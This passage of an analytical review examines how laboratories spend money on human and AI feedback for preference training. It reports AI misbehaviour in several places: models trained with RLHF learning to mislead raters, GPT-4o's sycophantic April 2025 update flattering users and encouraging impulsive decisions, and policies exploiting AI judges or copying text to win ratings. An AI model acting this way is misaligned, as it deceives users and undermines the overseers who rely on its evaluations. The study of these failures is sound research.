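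The 100 human labels alone would have given 58%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. If the judge and the people disagreed on 17 of the 100 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points, about as precise as 150 human labels alone. More AI labels would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias with only 100 human labels. Statisticians call this correction method prediction-powered inference.

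Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, improve on it by applying only part of the correction when the judge is good. Let $B$ be the judge's true bias, $v$ the variance of the full correction, and $a$ the share of the correction applied. In a simplified version of their analysis, the expected squared error is

$$(1-a)^2 B^2 + a^2 v$$

and the best choice is $a = B^2/(B^2+v)$. In the example, $v$ is about 16. If the judge is really off by 10 points, the laboratory should apply 86% of the correction, and the typical error falls only slightly, from 4.0 to 3.7 points. If the judge is off by just 2 points, it should apply 20%, and the typical error falls to 1.8 points. A full correction would then mostly add noise from the small human sample.

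In training, the same idea applies to the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the model. The method compares the gradients from human labels and the judge's labels on the same pairs, and adjusts how much of the correction it applies as training goes on.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter reward model, treating the labels in a public dataset as human labels. They kept 1% of these, or about 780, and simulated the judge by reversing 20% of the rest. The 780 labels alone gave 64% accuracy, a full correction gave 70%, and the adjustable correction gave 77%. In DPO training with a judge that was wrong 10% of the time, the adjustable correction reached 72% accuracy with 5% of the human labels, while human labels alone reached 68% with 30% of them.

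Random reversals are easy to correct, so the tests with real, biased judges are more informative. The table shows reward model accuracy with 5% of the human labels.

| Judge's agreement with the human labels | Human labels only | Both sources pooled | Full correction | Adjustable correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
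| 50% (untrained judge) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels helped when the judge was good and hurt when it was poor, whereas the adjustable correction helped every time. The last row is suspicious, though, because an untrained judge's labels contain no information about people's preferences, yet using them raised accuracy by five points. Some of that gain must come from another source, perhaps a smoothing effect on training, and the gains in the other rows may be overstated for the same reason. These tests also measured how well the model ranked existing pairs, not the quality of a policy's outputs.

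The correction is valid only if the human-labelled pairs resemble the pairs that the judge labels alone. The judge's bias can change when the policy changes, so Frankel and colleagues' version for online training estimates the bias again at every step, using new outputs. They could do this because a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. Without such a program, human raters would have to compare new outputs, so an AI judge may reduce the number of new labels the laboratory has to buy, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

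The kind of human judgement also matters. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a budget between true values and cheaper judgements of which of two AI estimates is closer to the truth. Suppose two models rate a message's politeness at 7 and 8 out of 10. A person who thinks it deserves a 4 would choose the 7, but so would a person who thinks it deserves a 6.9, so the comparison can't show that both models are far too generous.

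Dong and colleagues prove that some true values are essential, however cheap the comparisons are. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. The paper's method estimates statistical quantities and does not train a policy, but comparisons alone could also be insufficient when people only choose between two AI judges' verdicts or explanations. If the judges share an error, the laboratory needs people to judge the outputs themselves.

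### Where human labels keep their value

When a task is new, the laboratory has no record of where the AI judge makes mistakes. *The Differential Reasoning Router* describes an e-commerce system for this situation.

For each item, this 2026 system estimates whether a quick AI answer is enough, whether longer reasoning would help, or whether both would be unreliable, in which case it sends the item to a person. The human labels then help improve the instructions, the training data and the router's estimates, so the company can start with a fixed budget for human review and adjust it as results come in.

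Liu and colleagues found that AI judges with search and other tools were often more reliable than non-specialist annotators on mathematics, coding and fact-checking, and usually cheaper. Once a laboratory has confirmed that the judge works on these tasks, non-specialist annotators may add little.

Contested questions are harder to hand over to an AI judge, because a judge can predict some people's preferences better than others'. Liu and colleagues largely avoided such questions by prioritizing objective pairs with little controversy and dropping pairs that annotators could not decide. Their success with few human labels is therefore mainly evidence about pairs on which people tend to agree.

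Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested how to spend human labels when preferences differ between people. A small model predicts which answer each person would prefer, and three stronger models provide a second opinion. If the small model gives the first answer a probability $p$ and the stronger models' average is $\mu$, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is

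$$\mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

The error is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, whatever the stronger models predict, but 0.57 when $p$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.3. The method would therefore ask the person about confident predictions that conflict with the stronger models' predictions before asking about uncertain ones. It can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, or to a group the developer considers especially important.

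With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from true labels for all of them. Choosing the pairs the small model was least certain about achieved 40% to 49%. However, the people were invented profiles with synthetic preferences, and the "human" labels came from the same dataset. In a small test of the written answers, 13 real raters ranked the method's policies about as highly on average as those trained with all the true labels.

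When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the profiles and gave no extra weight to badly predicted ones, more than a third of the labels went to the chosen group. That group's labels became much more accurate, while the other profiles' labels became somewhat less accurate. But changing these weights moved the trained policies' scores by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets where they tried it. The weights affected the policy less than choosing informative pairs did.

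Finally, the laboratory needs human labels to check the judge, because a consistent judge can still be biased. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling judge agreed with its own majority verdict in 92% of its votes on helpfulness, but repeated votes remove only random errors. Their human check of the marking judge was also too small to be precise. The agreement rate was 76% on 50 comparisons, with a standard error of six points, so the true rate could easily be 65% or 85%.

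Reducing that error to two points would take about 460 comparisons, or a little over $1,000 at $2.33 each. Having two people judge every pair would double the cost, but it would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between raters. On summaries, Banerjee and colleagues' two annotators agreed only 60% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not have agreed with both more often than that. The laboratory should draw the pairs from the current policy and repeat the check whenever the policy's outputs have changed noticeably.

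## Studies of human raters

An experimenter can set a simulated rater's reliability directly, but a laboratory has to make human raters more reliable by hiring different people, writing better instructions, giving raters AI assistance or paying them to take longer. Several studies have measured how well these steps work, but few went on to train a policy on the resulting labels.

### Specialists and crowdworkers

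MultiPref, the set of 10,461 comparisons behind HyPER, is useful for comparing kinds of rater because two crowdworkers and two screened specialists judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two specialists gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate answer. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where both raters in each group agreed. Even there, the two groups gave different answers on 23.6% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier than the rest, so 9.2% is likely a minimum.

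The two groups nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order. Jha did not train any reward models, but suspects that disagreements between the groups would affect them more than they affect rankings, because reward models learn from individual pairs. Random disagreements would partly cancel out in a reward model too, but a consistent difference in what the two groups value would not.

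MultiPref has no answer key, so it can't show that the specialists were more accurate. But three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the specialists, so an AI judge will look better if a laboratory checks it against crowdworkers instead of specialists.

Two studies connect disagreement among MultiPref's 227 raters to training. One of them, *RE-PO* (2025), estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives less weight to labels from unreliable raters. It found that most raters were reliable but a noticeable minority were less so. Two small models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval than the same models trained with ordinary DPO.

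*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead used agreement among the four raters to estimate how strong each preference was. This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, or matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. Saving 30% of the pairs does not justify paying for four judgements on each, so the method mainly suits laboratories that already have repeated votes. Cheaper signals did not work as well. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using the time they took did not help.

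Neither study compared a policy trained on the specialists' labels with one trained on the crowdworkers' labels. Without that comparison, the argument for paying several times as much for specialists has to depend on whether the prompts need specialist knowledge.

### Disagreement that is not error

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters preferred different outputs on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The disagreements had four kinds of cause: unclear requests, differences of style, differing views on when a model should refuse, and genuine errors. More skilled raters would help mainly with the errors. For the other three, the laboratory has to decide what it wants or whose preferences should count.

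Treating all disagreement as error can waste money. Suppose that one pair in five is a matter of taste, with people evenly split, and that the rest have a right answer. Raters who never made a mistake would still agree only 90% of the time. The agreement formula would put their reliability at about 95%, and no amount of training or pay would remove the apparent 5% error. The reward model can't correct for this by itself, because standard reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous choice from the majority side of a real split, according to *Diverging Preferences*.

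Clearer instructions can settle some of these questions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, three experts judged whether each answer was correct. Improving the instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 61% to 75%. If the experts' errors were independent, their reliability rose from about 85% to 91%, and each label counted as 0.67 effective comparisons instead of 0.48, which is 39% more information from experts who cost $250 an hour. But instructions can make everyone apply the same mistaken rule, so a laboratory should check some of the new labels against an independent judge.

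### AI assistance in a fact-checking task

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested many forms of AI assistance on one realistic task at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers in real conversations was accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers set the reference labels by majority vote.

The AI checker, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted runs, the team took the most common verdict as the checker's answer and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence.

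The AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority of five or six of them. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and only 15% of the sentences needed human ratings. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

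Next, nine groups of raters each saw a different part of the checker's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of these groups on the 280 hard sentences. The "about 45%" is inferred from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
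| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the group given search results and selected evidence did significantly better than the unaided group. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, even though they had been told it could be wrong. Search results without selected evidence made little difference (68.7%), as did a short form of debate in which raters saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts (64.9%).

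These groups produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help, so the team ran the evidence condition again with more raters. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the original unaided raters. But people who had taken part before could join the repeat, so practice may account for some of the difference.

A later wave of experiments suggests that it does. By then, raters from the same pool had more experience, and unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining human and AI verdicts by confidence raised accuracy to 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, both about three percentage points above the AI alone, so evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1%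 to 70.0%. By the effective-comparisons formula, that assistance reduced the information in each judgement by about 30%.

By the same formula, each judgement by the practised raters is worth 1.7 times as much as one by the original group. They may have worked more slowly, though. Raters in the first wave completed 25 sentences an hour, while those in the later wave averaged 13. Three of the four later groups had assistance, which always slowed people down, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came with experience. If the unaided group was as slow as the later wave's average, the information gained per hour fell slightly.

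Evidence raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, which makes each judgement worth 1.8 times as much. It therefore saves rater hours only if raters spend less than 1.8 times as long on each sentence, and Jain and colleagues report that evidence added a lot of time.

Paying for accuracy had little effect. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but unaided accuracy on the hard sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus seemed to help on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. It did not stop raters from following mistaken AI verdicts that they were shown.

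### Assistance on other tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving one of the same researchers, found less benefit from both assistance and combining verdicts. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight safety-related datasets, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three-person majorities were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Their mistakes differed enough that choosing the correct verdict whenever either was right would have given 78.0% accuracy.

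One form of assistance showed raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Another split the question into parts and filled in the parts the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on questions the AI got wrong alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. Assistance helped raters on questions the AI got right, so the average hid this loss. When an assisted rater repeats the AI's mistake, the laboratory pays for a human label but gets the same label an AI judge would have given.

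The effects also varied widely by task. Both methods raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points. But showing possible answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions, where the assistant had no web search. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with possible answers and to 84.9% with divided questions. Accuracy was not reliably higher when tasks took longer.

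Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence did not help either. The team tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. This method depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. The fact-checker's confidence was a good guide, but Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 73% of the time. A laboratory should test how well its AI's confidence predicts errors on its own task before using it to decide which items people see.

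### Debate as an aid to raters

Debate has done better in a larger test with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each making three contributions of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting figure was low partly because about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. With a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, which could be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

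Correcting false beliefs is valuable, but 57.6% accuracy is still close to chance. A label at that accuracy provides 0.023 effective comparisons, so matching one noise-free label would take more than 40 such labels, and the rater must read up to 600 words of argument for each.

Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Voting uses several people's time on one question. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time, so by the effective-comparisons formula a group of three would have to be right about 70% of the time to provide as much information as three separate judgements.

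Asking people how confident they are looks like a better use of the budget. The judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 made up 27.6% of the sample and were right 75% of the time. Under the formula, their labels alone carry about a third more information than all the labels weighted equally, because the other labels are close to coin tosses. But the confident group was small, so the true figure could be quite different.

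Debate may need a stronger debater than the one in the fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue both sides, and their debate condition gave raters twice as much text as the next longest condition. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, found gains for three of five model pairings, and only where the critic had a usable advantage.

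### What it costs to check raters

A laboratory that pays for reliable feedback has to check that the feedback is reliable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for preferences than for tasks such as image labelling. A careful rater may legitimately disagree with the expert who checks the work. The trained model's performance is little help, because it can only be measured later and depends on all the raters' labels together.

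In their model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Suppose that careful people agree with one another 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did. If $c$ is the share of pairs that the rater judges carefully, the rater will agree with a careful expert at a rate of

$$0.5 + 0.23\,c$$

A rater who is careful 90% of the time agrees with the expert on 70.7% of pairs, and one who is careful 70% of the time agrees on 66.1%. A gap that small equals two standard errors only with about 400 checked pairs. At seven minutes per pair and $120 an hour, checking one rater costs about $5,600. Checking a team of 40 would cost $224,000, more than many laboratories would spend on the labels.

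Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves instead. The rater judges some pairs twice, and random choices make the two judgements less consistent. If fully careful raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, the expected agreement is $0.5 + 0.4\,c^2$, where $c$ is the share of judgements made carefully. The share is squared because agreement exceeds chance only when both judgements are careful. The same two raters would then agree with themselves 82% and 70% of the time, and about 45 repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart. That takes around five hours of the rater's time and no expert time. If careful raters repeated their choice only 74% of the time, as people in the earlier chatbot study did on clear preferences, it would take about 155 pairs.

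Self-consistency checks can detect carelessness, but a rater who always prefers the longer answer would pass them easily. The laboratory still needs an expert to detect bias.

How a bonus depends on the check also matters. Liu and colleagues compare a single bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the laboratory worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a single bonus. Thresholds are especially unreliable with small samples. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of scoring at least 80% on six ratings, so many mediocre raters would collect the bonus.

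### When the policy improves and the raters do not

Rater reliability can also change because the policy changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After preference training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task. The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before, and the raters put in at least as much effort.

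Raters' accuracy on programs, counting both kinds of mistake, fell from 68.7% to 54.3% after training. If their errors were random, a judgement made after training would carry only about a nineteenth as much information as one made before. On the reading task, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, so on balance the labels would have rewarded wrong answers.

The study used small models and 45 raters, who judged whether single outputs were correct instead of comparing two. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled raters or more time would have made the drop smaller. The drop may therefore be a different size in a laboratory's own comparisons. But the drop they measured is much larger than the fall from 75% to 65% assumed in earlier examples, so that assumption does not look pessimistic.

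Fresh comparisons can thus lose value as the policy improves, unless the raters improve too. Suppose a noise-free comparison of new outputs is worth $g$ times as much as one of old outputs, and let $r$ be the raters' reliability. At equal prices, fresh labels are the better purchase only if

$$g\,(2r_{\text{new}}-1)^2 > (2r_{\text{old}}-1)^2$$

If raters are 75% reliable on old outputs and fresh labels have the tenfold advantage that Asghari and colleagues measured, fresh labels are the better choice as long as reliability on new outputs stays above 58%. If the advantage is only twofold, reliability on new outputs has to stay above 68%. The 54.3% measured on programs would be too low in both cases.

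Better evaluation is worth most when rater reliability is low, so a laboratory should measure reliability on the current policy's outputs before it buys each large batch of feedback. It can measure the team as a whole instead of each rater. On questions that a specialist can settle, about 90 checks spread across the team would be enough to detect a fall in reliability from 75% to 65%, and would cost roughly $1,300.

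## What laboratories have reported from their own training

Laboratories' own papers show how developers have used human feedback on real products, with raters and budgets that few academic teams could match. They are best read as case reports, because a laboratory has usually changed its raters, prompts and training settings by the time it collects a new batch of labels, and it rarely trains a second model without those labels for comparison. OpenAI did make this comparison in 2019, as did Anthropic in 2022.

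### OpenAI's move from continuous collection to batches

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* tested the most on-policy schedule possible, in which raters judged outputs from a policy that had already learned from almost all the earlier labels. On summaries, this policy did better than one trained on the same number of old labels. The paper warns that results varied considerably between runs and that the gap on its automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise.

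Continuous collection also made it hard to check the raters. By the time the labelling company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its policy learned to copy without the team noticing. On news articles, it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and raters could work quickly by mainly checking whether a sentence came from the article. The team concluded that collecting feedback in large batches was the right compromise, because a longer wait between batches leaves time for quality control.

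Stiennon and colleagues followed that plan a year later, retraining the reward model after each batch on all the labels collected so far. Their 64,832 comparisons took thousands of rater hours and a lot of the researchers' own time. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%), so training the raters further would probably not have raised that figure much.

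The same project shows that a fixed evaluator can become less accurate as the policy improves. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with the raters about 57% of the time on outputs from the supervised models. On outputs from policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, or chance level, while the learned reward models still agreed with the raters 62% of the time.

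For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs, which yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ouyang and colleagues screened their main raters for the ability to spot harmful outputs and for sensitivity to different groups' preferences. They also hired a separate group without the screening test. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. People who notice more may well disagree more, so agreement alone may not show whether the screening was worth the money.

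### Anthropic's weekly refresh

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Anthropic spent much less effort on checking labels than OpenAI had. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the team decided whom to keep by the quality and variety of their writing, not by which responses they preferred. The team hoped that varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. A label from OpenAI's summarisation raters would carry two to four times as much information as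 one from these crowdworkers under the effective-comparisons formula, depending on whether the researchers are treated as the reference judge or as equally fallible raters. Part of that difference must come from the task, because people's tastes differ more over open-ended conversation than over short summaries.

The helpfulness data came from three kinds of model. The table also shows how accurately the final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted the crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs from each kind of model.

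| Source of the outputs | Helpfulness comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with human feedback, refreshed about weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

The weekly refresh ran for about five weeks and averaged some 4,400 comparisons a week. In each cycle, the team trained the best policy it could, gave it to the crowdworkers, added their new choices to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Training on human feedback tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

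Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the older data, but the new assistant was also trained with about 20% more labels and better settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two policies trained only for helpfulness. One policy's reward model was fitted to the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs, and the other's to the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each source in the table. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

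This test has the right baseline, since both policies trained on their own new samples but used different human data. It still can't show how much the weekly refresh helped. Only a third of the labels in the mixture came from refreshed policies, and another third came from best-of-16 samples, which need no new round of policy training. The two runs also differed in their prompts, many of which came from each run's own comparison data. Bai and colleagues add that their crowdworkers probably improved over the project, which would have made the newer labels more reliable. The result is good evidence for including comparisons of outputs better than the starting model's, but weaker evidence for any particular refresh schedule.

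The drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% matters just as much for the budget. Used as an evaluator, a reward model that is right 67% of the time provides about half as much information per judgement as one that is right 74% of the time. Old training data can't fully explain the drop, because this reward model had already learned from the refreshed comparisons, though it had seen fewer of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that good outputs are harder to tell apart, that the data contains few very good ones, and that two good outputs tend to have similar scores. They take this as a reason to collect more fresh data, but it could equally be a reason to improve the raters, because the test counts the crowdworkers' choices as correct, and some of the measured errors may come from inconsistency in those choices.

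The reward model also overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the trained policies. A significant part of the gap arose because the conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in tests with crowdworkers it wrote every reply. Fresh comparisons therefore supply realistic conversations as well as current outputs, a benefit that experiments with a fixed list of prompts don't measure.

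Bai and colleagues asked directly whether to invest in more data or in larger reward models. For helpfulness, their fitted formula for reward model accuracy is

$$0.72 + 0.007 \ln\!\left(\frac{P}{10^{11}}\right) + 0.015 \ln\!\left(\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage points and doubling the model adds 0.5. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the larger model brought the larger gain, so a laboratory should fit this curve to its own data before choosing.

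Some of Anthropic's problems came from the raters or their instructions, and more data of the same kind would not have solved them. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. In the safety data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to ask future raters for the best reply rather than the more harmful one, which would not necessarily require more labels.

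### Meta's successive rounds

Meta collected far more labels for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta gathered in 14 batches on a weekly schedule and used for five successive versions of the policy. These would have cost about $950,000 at 67 cents each, or $3.3 million at the $2.33 calculated earlier for a long answer. The true cost may be higher, because raters also had to write the prompts and the conversations averaged nearly four turns.

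Meta first paid people to write example answers. It stopped at 27,540 after manually checking 180 examples and finding that the model's own outputs were often as good as the human-written ones. It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Meta also found that data from different labelling vendors produced models of markedly different quality.

Meta collected comparisons of the latest model version's outputs before each new round of tuning, because the reward model could quickly become less accurate as those outputs changed. Reward model accuracy rose as the weekly batches accumulated and had not levelled off. But each batch added more labels as well as newer outputs, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

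Each later label was probably less useful than an earlier one. Raters marked how strongly they preferred the better output, and the share of pairs they called "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew as the policy improved. On helpfulness, Meta's reward model predicted the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when one output was "significantly better", but 54.7% of the time for these near-ties. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy.

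Meta also found a risk in relying only on recent outputs. For most of the project, it sampled several outputs per prompt and trained the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward model score. The third version, trained only on the second version's samples, got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team reports that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures. Meta also kept older public comparisons in the reward model's training data and saw no harm from them.

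*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more selective use of old and new labels. In each round, Meta collected comparisons between the outputs of two of its latest models for each prompt, and made the prompts harder as the policy improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This division fits the earlier experiments on coverage and on-policy training.

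For both purposes, Meta discarded pairs that raters had judged similar, so it paid for labels it did not use. Raters also spent some of their time improving the preferred output, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Given Pan and colleagues' results on preferred outputs, the editing may have been a good use of the money.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

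When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it had feedback that was fresh, plentiful and almost free. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a hundred had rated one reply a week, OpenAI would have received five million ratings a week, more than three times the total number of comparisons collected for Llama 2-Chat.

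OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company used these ratings. Its training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

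The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the new model's flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. But the trial relied on much the same evaluator as the new reward signal, namely users' immediate reactions. If people tend to reward agreement, a policy trained to please them will also do well when they test it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded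 well, and later called this the wrong decision.

More ratings would not have helped, because averaging does not remove a shared preference for agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up is reporting a real preference but cannot know whether the advice will turn out well.

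OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the damage the thumbs signal did. The company changed several things at once, reports no version trained without the signal, and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. This supports the claim that the ratings contributed, but not that they were the sole cause. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the summarisation project, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

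Most of the remedies OpenAI announced were improvements to evaluation. It promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing by experts, and a rule that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the measured results look good. It also planned an early-access phase to get feedback from volunteers. The doubts of a few experts had proved more informative than a very large number of user ratings, and they were cheap to obtain. They are easy to overrate in hindsight, though, because testers presumably have vague doubts about many models that turn out to be fine.

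### How people, AI judges and automatic checks divide the work

By 2025, human comparisons could be several steps removed from the reward that the policy received. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok:

1. Human comparisons train an ordinary reward model.
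2. For open-ended prompts, this reward model picks the best of several outputs from the supervised model, and the chosen output becomes a reference answer. Reasoning tasks use a known correct answer instead.
3. An AI judge, also trained on human preferences, compares each new output from the policy with the reference answer.
4. Where possible, a program checks the output directly, for instance by running the code.

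The policy then trains with PPO on the results of steps 3 and 4. According to the paper, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used similar AI judges and automatic checks for its V3 and R1 models.

To test whether more prompts would improve the policy, the ByteDance team added five million to its existing one million and saw no gain. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the AI judge scored the policy's output above the reference answer, which should have been hard to beat. When the researchers read these outputs, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well because of superficial patterns.

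The team got better results by changing how it used its evaluators. It kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, where the policy had not yet learned to exploit the judge. It also trained on coding tasks first, then added mathematics, then everything else. Together these changes improved an internal test score by 1.1 points over training on the original million prompts. Automatic checks were hardest to exploit, followed by the AI judge given a known correct answer, and then the AI judge given a chosen reference. The experiment added no new human comparisons, but it shows at production scale that extra on-policy samples can add little when the evaluator is easy to exploit.

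For work that no program can check, laboratories now pay professionals to write down what a good answer looks like. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on these workers, follows a writer hired by the training-data company Mercor. On one project, several hundred people wrote possible user requests, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for judging any answer, often called a rubric. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on rubrics.

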